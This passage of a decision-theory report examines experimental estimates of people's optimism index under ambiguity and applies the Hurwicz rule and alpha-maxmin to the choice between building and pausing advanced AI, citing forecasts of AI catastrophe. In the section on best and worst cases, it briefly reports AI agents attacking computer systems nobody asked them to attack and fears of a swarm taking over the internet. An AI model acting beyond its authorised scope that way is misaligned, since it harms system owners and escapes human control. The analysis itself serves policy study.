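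She could avoid the ambiguity completely by holding equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown chances. If she then moves a little money from one to the other, the larger payoff gets a weight of 2α/3 and the smaller one a weight of 2(1 − α)/3. The move is worthwhile only if the account she is leaving costs more than (1 − α)/α times as much as the one she is buying. With an index of 0.4 this ratio is 1.5, so she keeps the amounts equal unless one price is more than 50% higher than the other. With an index of one half, any price difference makes her move some money. Her index can therefore be inferred from how large a price difference she ignores.

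The average index was 0.485, and nine people in ten had an index between 0.29 and 0.60. Ahn and colleagues could not reject an index of exactly one half for 66 per cent of the subjects. Another 25 per cent had a significantly lower index and 10 per cent a significantly higher one, and nobody had an index of zero. Failing to reject one half is weak evidence that a subject's index is one half, because her choices may be too erratic to reveal a different one. The estimates also assume that people considered every possible division of the remaining two thirds. If someone with an estimated index of 0.29 considered a range only half as wide, her true index would be about 0.09.

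Some of what looks like an attitude to unknown odds may be a general attitude to good and bad outcomes. When the researchers allowed for people giving extra weight to high or low payoffs even at known odds, they classed only 10 per cent as averse to ambiguity and 3 per cent as seeking it. About a quarter were optimistic or pessimistic in this general sense.

Binmore and colleagues looked for caution in a different way, in laboratories at Harvard and University College London. They used a version of Ellsberg's urn with cards and varied the proportion of red cards, while the rest were black or white in an unknown mix. Let r₁ be the proportion of red at which a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Let r₂ be the proportion at which she is indifferent between betting on black or white and betting on red or white. Under the Hurwicz rule, each comparison gives a value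 for the index:

α = r₁ / (1 − r₁) and α = (1 − 2r₂) / (1 − r₂).

With an index of 0.25, r₁ is 0.20 and r₂ is 0.43, while with an index of one half both are one third. About a third of the pairs of answers were close to one third on both comparisons, compared with about 6 per cent expected from random answers. Binmore and colleagues had expected more caution. They found a mild tendency towards it but concluded that an index well below one half did not fit their data.

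The two comparisons also gave different results. In the last version of the experiment, 73 per cent of answers to the first comparison were on the cautious side of one third, but only 48 per cent of answers to the second were. A researcher who used only the first would have reported widespread ambiguity aversion.

Dimmock and colleagues mention two further estimates, which correspond to an index of 0.44 for a group of Chinese investors and 0.39 for 64 students who bet on the returns of an unknown stock. The second is from Baillon and others. All these averages are a little below one half. They suggest that mild caution is common and that hardly anyone follows maximin, at least with small prizes, but individuals differ far more than the averages do.

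### Gains and losses

Many researchers have found that people who avoid unknown odds when they might win seek them when they might lose. Dimmock and colleagues asked respondents to imagine losing $15 if a purple ball came up. The average index was 0.54, compared with 0.44 for gains.

If this difference is real, a person's choice can depend on how it is described. Suppose utility equals money and she knows nothing about the odds. She can have $50 for certain or an option that pays $100 or nothing. With an index of 0.44 the option scores 44, so she takes the $50. Now suppose she first receives $100 and must then choose between losing $50 for certain and an option that loses her $100 or nothing. With an index of 0.54 for losses the option scores −46, which is better than −50, so she takes it. In both cases, the certain option leaves her with $50 and the other leaves her with $100 or nothing.

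Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, found no such reversal. They repeated the card experiment with groups of 80 to 90 people in London. Some groups could win money, while others received £25 in plastic coins and could lose up to £20. About 43 per cent of choices were consistent with ambiguity aversion in the groups that could win, and about 46 per cent in the groups that could lose. The difference was not significant.

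Neither experiment settles the matter. People who received coins a few minutes earlier may not feel they are losing anything, since they go home with at least as much as they brought. Dimmock and colleagues chose imaginary losses partly to avoid this problem, but people may not know how they would react to a real loss. Voorhoeve and colleagues acknowledge that most other studies found a shift. An index measured with prizes is therefore a poor guide to how someone would choose if she could lose a great deal.

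### Asking the same person again

If the index is a lasting feature of a person, she should give similar answers when a researcher repeats the question. Dimmock and colleagues tested this by asking each respondent two check questions, one with a known chance 10 percentage points above her matching probability and one with a known chance 10 points below it. Forty-two per cent contradicted an earlier choice at least once. These contradictions do not seem to have distorted the average index much, because it was 0.45 among the 1,232 people who answered both check questions correctly.

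Voorhoeve and colleagues took each person through the same set of choices four times with different colours. Only 9 per cent gave identical answers every time, and 28 per cent were highly inconsistent. Consistency was related to some attitudes but not to others:

| Choices consistent with | Most consistent people | Least consistent people |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | 45% | 43% |
| Ambiguity neutrality | 63% | 34% |
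| Ambiguity seeking | 11% | 33% |

(The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because some choices fit two attitudes.) Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest that people who seem to seek ambiguity are often undecided. If so, a high measured index may reflect indecision rather than boldness. Caution was about as common among consistent people as among inconsistent ones, so it is harder to dismiss as carelessness. Voorhoeve and colleagues also cite an experiment by Duersch and others in which 29 per cent of people chose differently when asked the same question again after a short interval. Because the interval was short, this result is better evidence of noise in people's answers than of whether an attitude lasts for years.

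Small changes in procedure matter too. In the US survey, people who had just answered questions about known risks were more averse to ambiguity than people who had not, though the order of the questions gave them no reason to be more cautious.

Together, these results rule out the simple view that each person has one constant α and that the plain Hurwicz rule, with that α, describes all her choices under uncertainty. A weaker version remains possible, in which a person has a roughly constant index for gains and applies it to a range of probabilities that changes with the evidence. Even then, her index may change when she faces losses, and one session of questions gives only a rough estimate of it.

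### Whether a measured index has any authority

A measured index describes how someone chose, which may not be how she should have chosen. A permissivist can still give it some authority, for the same reason that a person's utilities have authority over her decisions. If what she should do depends partly on what she cares about, and she cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about securing good ones, she can reasonably choose accordingly.

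But this argument applies only to the part of the measurement that reflects her attitude. If her index is low because she suspects cheating, she should give up the suspicion once she learns it is false. If the index changes with the order of the questions, she has no reason to prefer one result to the other. Someone who takes the $50 under one description and the gamble under the other can compare the two descriptions and decide which choice she stands by. She has more reason to follow that considered answer than either of her original ones.

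The precision she needs depends on the threshold. When option R could yield −1,000, its threshold against S was 0.96 under complete ignorance. Almost everyone in these experiments had an index far below that and would choose S, so errors in measuring the index would not affect the choice. When the evidence capped the probability of the catastrophe at 1 per cent, the threshold fell to 0.47. Someone with an index of 0.44 would then choose S, and someone with an index of 0.49 would choose R. A difference that small could come from the wording of a question, so a measured index would give her little reason to choose one option over the other.

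The kind of uncertainty may matter as much as the stakes. Voorhoeve and colleagues suspect that they found so much neutrality toward ambiguity because their subjects could see exactly how the bets worked, which made the experiment a "small world" in Savage's sense. They expect people to be more sensitive to ambiguity when they cannot list everything that might happen, as is usual with a new technology or a possible catastrophe. An index of about one half for a deck of cards is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would want to decide in those cases.

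She could instead imagine the catastrophic choice itself and work out which index fits her answer, but an index derived from her answer cannot be a reason for it. She can do better by considering several imaginary choices with similar stakes and different thresholds. If she would take one gamble with a threshold of 0.6 and refuse another with a threshold of 0.3, no index fits both answers, and she has to change one of them, revise the utilities or give up the rule.

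## What the rule says about building or pausing advanced AI

More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems, as Sandle described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reported in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

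Nobody appears to have published a study applying the Hurwicz rule to the choice between building and pausing advanced AI, though economists have compared the same extremes in other ways. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that AI could speed up growth or cause extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, evaluated scenarios ranging from extinction to an economy of abundance. The calculations below are this report's own and use illustrative utilities. Their best and worst cases come from people who take those outcomes seriously.

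### The best and worst case of each option

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes both the best and worst outcomes of building advanced AI. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and create widespread abundance. He also fears that people could lose control of it. In a recent incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and that the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

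Others describe a worse outcome. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to the institute's *The Problem* (2024). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that such AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he calls for a pause now. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

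At best, a pause would give people time to make AI safe and let them enjoy most of its benefits later. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers must make each generation of AI safe enough before they build the next, and that this takes time even if AI does most of the work. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, although he favours slower development over a halt. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society "may need the option to buy time".

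People disagree most about the worst case of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thinks a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). In *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (2026), Vennavally-Rao reports that the AI researcher David Krueger warns that a slowdown that does not go far enough would leave extinction "just a matter of time".

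A pause could also become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that investors would lose interest and might not return, and that never developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Meanwhile, the world would face its other dangers without the help of better AI. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe.

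Some of these worst cases end in extinction and others leave a poorer or less free world. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence and lists what could happen if governments choose wrongly. Refusing to sign could lead to extinction, while halting development could mean losing the benefits of AI and falling behind countries that ignore the treaty. Someone who agrees with Krueger about weak slowdowns would have to list extinction under both options.

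### When both options can end in extinction

Let extinction have a utility of 0. Building yields 100 at best, while pausing yields 70 at best because its benefits arrive later. If either option could end in extinction, the Hurwicz scores are

H(build) = 100α

H(pause) = 70α.

Building scores higher at every index above zero, and the two options tie at zero. If the best result of pausing were 110 instead, perhaps because a careful transition would lead to a better society, pausing would score higher at every index above zero. A deep pessimist and a strong optimist would make the same choice in each case, because the rule selects the option with the better best outcome.

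A table of possible states makes this result look worse:

| | AI is safe already | AI is safe only with more time | AI is unsafe regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The only reason to pause comes from the second state, where pausing saves everyone's life. That state doesn't affect the Hurwicz scores, because pausing also yields its best payoff, 70, in the first state, and building also yields its worst payoff, 0, in the third. The Laplace rule favours pausing by 46.7 to 33.3. Minimax regret also favours pausing, because pausing falls short of the best available payoff by at most 30, while building can fall short by 70.

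Under the plain Hurwicz rule, therefore, making a catastrophe less likely does not improve an option's score unless the precaution makes the catastrophe impossible. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small, though never zero. Suppose careful development yields 95 at best and could still end in extinction. It scores 95α, so reckless development, which scores 100α, ranks higher at every index above zero. Most safety measures reduce a risk without eliminating it, so this is a serious objection to using the plain rule here.

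The comparison of best cases then depends on how much a delay reduces the value of the best outcome. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since all of these people will otherwise die of something. A long delay is therefore very bad for them. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations may consider a ten-year delay trivial and put the best result of pausing at 99.99. The rule still favours building at every positive index, even though the best result of building is only a hundredth of a point higher.

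### When the worst result of a pause is survivable

Now suppose that pausing could at worst lead to long stagnation or an oppressive government, with a utility of 40. Building still yields 100 or 0, so the scores are

H(build) = 100α

H(pause) = 70α + 40(1 − α) = 40 + 30α.

The scores for building and pausing are equal when 70α = 40, so the threshold index α* is 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone with an index of 0.44, the average that Dimmock and colleagues found for gains, scores building at 44 and pausing at 53.2, so they pause. Someone with an index of 0.6 builds.

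The choice now depends on the index, but also on the utilities. If extinction has a utility of −1,000 and everything else stays the same, the worst outcomes of building and pausing differ by 1,040 and the best by 30. The threshold rises to 1,040/1,070, or about 0.97, so only an extreme optimist builds. If extinction has a utility of 0 but the best result of building has a utility of 10,000, the differences are 40 and 9,930. The threshold then falls to 40/9,970, or about 0.004, so nearly everyone builds.

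A mere change of unit would have left the threshold where it was. Lowering the utility of extinction alone expresses a different judgement about how bad extinction is compared with the other outcomes, and known odds can make that judgement concrete. Imagine offering a person a lottery that yields either the best result of building or extinction. She can ask herself how high a chance of extinction she would accept to exchange each result of pausing for this lottery:

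| Utility of extinction | Best result of building | Accepted risk, leaving the good pause (70) | Accepted risk, leaving the poor pause (40) | Threshold α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% | 60% | 0.57 |
| −1,000 | 100 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.004 |
| −10,000 | 10,000 | 49.7% | 49.8% | 0.50 |

Even a utility scale from 0 to 100 implies a willingness to give up a good pause for a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise the best result of building. Many people would refuse that gamble, so extinction should have a utility below 0 on their scale.

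The two accepted risks also determine the threshold. If s is the risk she would accept to leave the good pause and r is the risk she would accept to leave the poor one, then

α* = (1 − r) / (1 − r + s).

Someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk to leave the good pause and a 5 per cent risk to leave the poor one has a threshold of 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99. Someone who would accept risks of 20 and 50 per cent has a threshold of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Either person can work out her threshold this way without inventing utilities, but she has to answer unpleasant questions about known odds before considering the index.

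Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people alive today. His simplest model counts only their life expectancy, and launching superintelligence raises it as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97 per cent. He does not call such a risk acceptable, because the model leaves out other considerations, such as who receives the extra years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Two people who disagree this much about the outcomes could have the same index and still reach opposite conclusions.

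The threshold of 0.004 also assumes that a pause permanently forfeits nearly all the gains, as wolajacy fears. People who hope for a temporary pause expect the gains to arrive later. If the best result of pausing is 9,990 instead of 70 and the worst is still 40, the gap between the best outcomes of building and pausing shrinks to 10 and the threshold rises to 0.8. A person who assigns an enormous value to a future with advanced AI must therefore estimate how much of that value would survive a delay. Her estimate changes the threshold by far more than any plausible error in measuring her index.

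### One remote possibility can reverse the choice

On the earlier scale, extinction has a utility of −1,000 and the best result of building has 100. A person with an index of 0.3 scores building at −670 and pausing at 49, so she strongly prefers to pause.

Someone then points out that a government could train a dangerous AI in secret during the pause, evade every inspection and lose control of it. If she adds this state to her table, the worst result of pausing falls from 40 to −1,000 and its score falls to −679. Building still scores −670, so she must now build. The threshold has dropped from 0.97 to 0, even if she thinks the new state is extremely improbable. The threshold was high only because the worst result of building was far below the worst result of pausing, so the drop is larger when extinction is worse.

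Adding a state that is not a danger of pausing can also make her switch. Suppose she adds a state in which an asteroid kills everyone whether or not anyone builds AI. Both options yield −1,000 in that state, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. But it lowers the worst result of pausing just as the secret project did, so she must again switch to building. Savage's sure-thing principle forbids such a reversal.

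Remote good outcomes cause a similar problem. With extinction at 0, listing a future worth 10,000 under building lowers the threshold for building from 0.57 to 0.004. Listing a future worth 110 under pausing gives pausing both the better best outcome and the better worst outcome, so it scores higher at every index. Anyone who controls the list of states can usually get the recommendation they want without mentioning the index.

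### What entitles a state to a place on the list

The most permissive answer is to list every logically possible state. Some possible accident would then end in extinction under either option, so the worst outcomes would always tie and the choice would depend only on the best outcomes. This makes the rule useless for the decisions where people most want to consider the worst case.

Stephen Gardiner's condition that maximin consider only realistic states is more helpful, but people disagree about which states are realistic. MIRI's scientists expect a catastrophe if developers build anything smarter than humans this decade, so they might exclude the good outcome of building. Building would then lead only to extinction, and the rule would favor any survivable pause at every index. Amodei would include the good outcome, and he would probably also include the one in which an authoritarian country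 builds advanced AI first.

Whether a reckless rival is realistic depends partly on what the rival would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two self-interested countries, one leading and one lagging. A mutual pause is easier to sustain if the winner would gain less. The countries are more inclined to race if they are certain that superintelligence is possible and don't think a catastrophe would be very bad. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither country can be sure that racing would bring victory. The model does not show that real governments would keep to an agreement, but someone could use it to decide which facts to investigate before adding a cheating rival to the list.

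A pause by one country and a verified worldwide pause have different worst cases, so a table with a single row for "pause" mixes up two options. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments. If only one country stops, its rivals can continue, so a state in which one of them causes a disaster clearly belongs on the list of possible states. That state is less realistic if inspectors verify a worldwide halt.

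The philosopher Huw Price offers a more exact test in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance may be small enough to ignore for a minor accident but far too large to ignore for extinction. This supports listing loss of control over AI as a possible outcome even if it seems unlikely. But extinction is just as disastrous if it comes from a secret project during a pause, so anyone who follows Price must apply the same probability cut-off to both.

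With any such cut-off, a tiny change in probability can reverse an important decision, which makes little sense. Suppose she ignores ways of going extinct that have a probability below one in a million. If she puts the probability of a secret catastrophic project at 0.9 in a million, she leaves that state out and pauses. If a new report then raises the probability to 1.1 in a million, she includes the state and builds.

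Like Gardiner's condition, the cut-off works only for someone who is not completely ignorant. *'We simply do not know'*, which concerns regulation, describes a deeper ignorance, in which people do not even know what kinds of harm to expect. Such people cannot complete the table. Someone who can complete it and call some of its states remote has information that the plain rule does not use.

### Using ranges of probability

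Alpha-maxmin, the Hurwicz rule applied to the highest and lowest expected utilities, uses that information. If the evidence shows that the probability of the secret project is at most one in a million, the possibility of the project lowers the lowest expected utility of pausing only from 40 to about 39.999. The threshold against building stays at 0.97, even if she still knows nothing about the probabilities of building's outcomes. She can therefore list remote states freely as long as she can also limit their probability.

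*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) calls this method the generalised Hurwicz criterion and traces the idea to another of Hurwicz's 1951 papers. Pettigrew uses the same name for a different rule.

In an example with more information, extinction again has a utility of 0. If we build, the probability of extinction is between 0.02 and 0.5, and survival has a utility of 100. If we pause, the probability of extinction is between 0.01 and 0.2, and survival has a utility of 70.

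| | Chance of extinction | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 2% to 50% | 50 | 98 | 50 + 48α |
| Pause | 1% to 20% | 56 | 69.3 | 56 + 13.3α |

The scores are equal when 34.7α = 6, so building scores higher when α is above about 0.17. Someone with an index of 0.1 pauses, and someone with 0.3 builds.

In this example, choosing an index is equivalent to choosing one probability from each range. An index of 0.44 gives the same scores as a 29 per cent chance of extinction from building and a 12 per cent chance from pausing. At the threshold, the equivalent chances are about 42 and 17 per cent. It may therefore be hard to tell whether people who argue in public about AI disagree about the evidence or about how much caution it calls for.

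### What forecasters currently estimate

The range of 2 to 50 per cent is not far-fetched, but published estimates measure different things. In May and June 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, which includes many disasters short of extinction. The institute asked separately about a world in which AI remains a capable assistant until 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then. It also runs a dashboard, launched in September, of forecasts by four leading AI models.

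Another common question is about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no date specified. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers this question. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models the same question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects individual researchers' figures for extinction alone.

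| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |
| Four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12.3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models | The same | Median 10%, most between 3.5% and 15.8% |
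| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | AI kills everyone, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The estimates depend heavily on the time horizon, and also on what counts as a catastrophe. The expert panel's 10 per cent for rapid progress falls to 5 per cent if the horizon is 2050 and 1 per cent if it is 2030. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

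Some critics think these numbers carry little information. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific although no data support it. Irving says he does not claim precision and his 50 per cent reflects unresolved debates about the most basic questions. The close agreement among language models may also be weak evidence, since they learned from much the same texts. If the critics are right, the case for a wide range is stronger, because nobody can rule out the low or the high estimates.

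Discussion does not necessarily narrow the range of estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 150 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent.

The most useful estimates for choosing between building and pausing would give the risk under each policy, but few people have published them. The panel's figures for slow and rapid progress come closest, but progress may be slow for reasons other than a pause, and a pause brings its own dangers, such as secret projects. The range of 1 to 20 per cent for pausing is therefore more speculative than the range for building.

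### How the estimates change the threshold

With utilities of 100, 70 and 0, different ranges give these results:

| Risk if we build | Risk if we pause | Threshold α* |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 50% | 1% to 20% | 0.17 |
| 0.12% to 50% | 0.12% to 20% | 0.17 |
| 2% to 70% | 1% to 20% | 0.48 |
| 2% to 50% | 1% to 2% | 0.39 |
| 2% to 50% | 1% to 30% | None: build at every index |
| 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% | None: build at every index |

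Replacing the lowest estimates with the sceptics' 0.12 per cent has almost no effect on the threshold. Raising the highest estimate for building to Williams's 70 per cent nearly triples it, so one extreme estimate can affect the threshold more than a thousand estimates in the middle of the range. Whoever draws up the range must therefore decide whose estimate is credible enough to set the upper limit, which is a milder form of the problem of remote states.

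The highest estimate of the risk from pausing matters just as much. If that risk could be above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, the lowest expected utility of pausing falls below 50. Building then has both the higher best-case and the higher worst-case expected utility, so even a complete pessimist builds. A pessimist who favours a pause therefore needs evidence that the pause would be fairly safe.

The last row uses the range that covers most of the language models' answers. At these utilities, building has an expected value of at least 84.2, so it beats even a risk-free pause, which is worth 70. But if extinction is worth −1,000, building has an expected value between −73.8 and 61.5 over the same range, and the risk-free pause is better at every index. In the original example, where the risk is 2 to 50 per cent for building and 1 to 20 per cent for pausing, valuing extinction at −1,000 raises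 the threshold from 0.17 to 0.94.

People who agree on exact probabilities don't need an index, but they still face this problem. Suppose they treat the expert panel's median for rapid progress, 10 per cent, as the chance of extinction if we build, and its median for slow progress, 2 per cent, as the chance if we pause. These figures overstate the risk of extinction, since they include lesser catastrophes. If extinction has a utility of 0, building is worth 90 and pausing 68.6. If it has a utility of −1,000, building is worth −10 and pausing 48.6. Pausing becomes the better choice when the utility of extinction falls below about −268. On these figures, anyone who would not give up the good pause for the best result of building if doing so carried an 8 per cent risk of extinction should choose to pause.

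## What could justify one index for everyone

A government deciding whether to let companies build advanced AI can either expose everyone to the result, including people who would have refused the gamble, or make everyone wait for the benefits, including people who may die before they arrive. Either decision binds people whose optimism indices differ, and no theorem determines which index a government should use on their behalf.

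Thoma (2023), in *Taking risks on behalf of another*, asks whether someone who chooses for others may use any attitude to risk that would be rational for herself, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people affected. Letting officials use their own attitudes would impose a few people's temperaments on millions. A single index for everyone therefore has to be justified by the public's attitudes or by a reason to use that particular index.

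### Averaging and voting

In the experiments described earlier, the average index for gains was between about 0.39 and 0.49. If everyone assigns the same utilities to the outcomes, scoring options with the average index gives the same ranking as averaging people's Hurwicz scores, because the score is linear in the index.

A majority vote can give a different result from averaging. Suppose three people have indices of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the threshold for building is 0.3. Their average index is 0.4, which is high enough to build, but two of the three would vote to pause. The two cautious people could complain that averaging let one extreme optimist decide for them, while the optimist could complain that voting ignored how far her index was above the threshold.

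Both methods also rely on weak data, because the experiments used only small prizes and nobody can survey people who have not been born.

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) questions whether other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. If such an attitude is only a person's judgement about how to pursue her goals, and not part of what is good for her, someone acting for her good has little reason to copy it. The paper makes a possible exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. It would cover a government's own voters, but not the foreigners and future people whom an AI catastrophe would also affect.

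Even with complete data, the result can depend on what the government averages. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives an example with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. His version uses a fair coin, but the arithmetic is the same if nobody knows the odds and both have an index of 0.25:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 |
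| Gamble | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 |

The gamble raises total welfare from 10 to 11 in both states, so a government that applies any index to total welfare will choose it. But each person scores the gamble at 2.75 and the status quo at 5, so both would refuse the gamble. Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes requires counting their individual evaluations. He points out that this conflicts with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes determines what we should do.

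The conflict disappears if everyone shares the same fate, as in extinction. It remains for disasters that some people survive and for the gains from AI, which may go mostly to a few people.

A temporary pause raises a further problem, because another government may decide when to end it. Jeleva and Rossignol (2019), in *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, model a product that may be harmful. The government can authorise it irrevocably, or prohibit it for one period and decide again after further research. Strong pessimists keep the ban whatever the results, and strong optimists authorise the product at once, so waiting appeals most to people with intermediate indices.

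In the model, an elected decision maker waits less often than would be best for society, even if the median voter's index equals the average. A decision maker also waits less often if someone else will make the second decision. Similarly, a government would have less reason to pause AI for safety research if it expected its successor to ignore the findings.

### Deferring to the more cautious

Buchak thinks that a person choosing for others should be more cautious than average. Her Risk Principle, which first appeared in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, applies when the chooser does not know the other person's attitude to risk. The chooser must then assume that the other person has the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. If the chooser does know the other person's attitude, she uses that.

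Buchak points out that a driver needs her passengers' permission to take them in a car with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because she was repairing the belts, even if the passengers would all have preferred to take the risk.

Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. She rejects maximin as unreasonable. Mogensen calculates that her limit gives the better of two equally probable outcomes a weight of 1/6. Buchak's theory concerns known probabilities, so it does not strictly imply an optimism index, but the closest equivalent is about 0.17. This is almost exactly the threshold in the earlier example with ranges of probability, where an index of 1/6 gives building a score of 58.0 and pausing a score of 58.2.

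Her example from climate policy shows how such caution can change a decision. An industrious policy gives future people a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −10,000 and otherwise yields 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance to 1 per cent but otherwise yields 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. An attitude close to her limit gives a weight of p^2.5 to a probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome. With that attitude, the industrious policy scores about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248, so the precautionary policy is better.

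An optimist could reasonably object that she loses a benefit because of an attitude she does not share. Buchak acknowledges she cannot explain why a complaint about too much risk should count for more than a complaint about too little. She relies on people ordinarily treating caution as the default when they choose for others. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention two methods that are more even-handed: averaging all reasonable attitudes, or ranking one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does so. The second method would often produce no ranking.

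In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) defends a milder preference for caution. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five would continue and three would turn back, although they all agree on the probabilities and on how good each outcome would be. The leader cannot consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

But Pettigrew would not give the most cautious people a veto. He thinks a person can reasonably be cautious enough to oppose nuclear power, but a government may still build reactors if the vast majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers. He proposes a weighted average in which cautious people count for more. If three people with indices of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their combined index is 0.29, just below the threshold of 0.3, instead of the 0.4 that equal weights would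 give. Pettigrew does not say how large the extra weight should be, so his proposal could justify many indices.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think consent explains the hikers' case better. The leader should not expose people to a serious risk they have not accepted. By contrast, a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without finding out how cautious he is.

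This does not settle what to do about AI, because nobody can get everyone's consent to build or pause it. A pause could also lead to deaths if it delayed cures or let a reckless rival build AI first. The driver's choice is easier because arriving late does little harm to anyone.

#### People who do not exist yet

Future people's attitudes may depend on the decision itself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman deciding when to have a child. A child born now would be cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. A different child, born later, would be bold and would certainly have a satisfactory life. The cautious child would prefer the safe life and the bold one would prefer the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude favours the other choice.

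Building advanced AI could change who is born and how they feel about risk, and so could a long pause. Buchak's default does not depend on what future people are like, so it avoids this problem, but it keeps the asymmetry she could not explain.

#### When caution favours extinction

Pettigrew shows that caution can lead to a conclusion few people would accept. He considers a donation that makes human extinction slightly less likely. It raises the probability of a long and very happy future three times as much as it raises the probability of a long and miserable one. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, so the donation increases expected utility.

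A risk-averse donor might give a probability p of doing at least as well as some outcome a weight of p^1.5. Pettigrew assumes that the happy future initially has a probability of one in a million, so for this donor an extra unit of probability on it counts for only about 0.0015 of a unit. An extra unit on the miserable future counts for about 1.5, because that future is the worst outcome. The harm therefore outweighs the benefit by more than 300 to one. The same reasoning favours a donation that hastens extinction, because it would make both long futures less likely.

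The plain Hurwicz rule has a similar implication. If survival could lead to anything from −100 to 100 and extinction guarantees 0, survival scores 200α − 100. Anyone with an index below one half must then prefer extinction. The earlier calculations about AI avoided this result only because extinction was their worst outcome.

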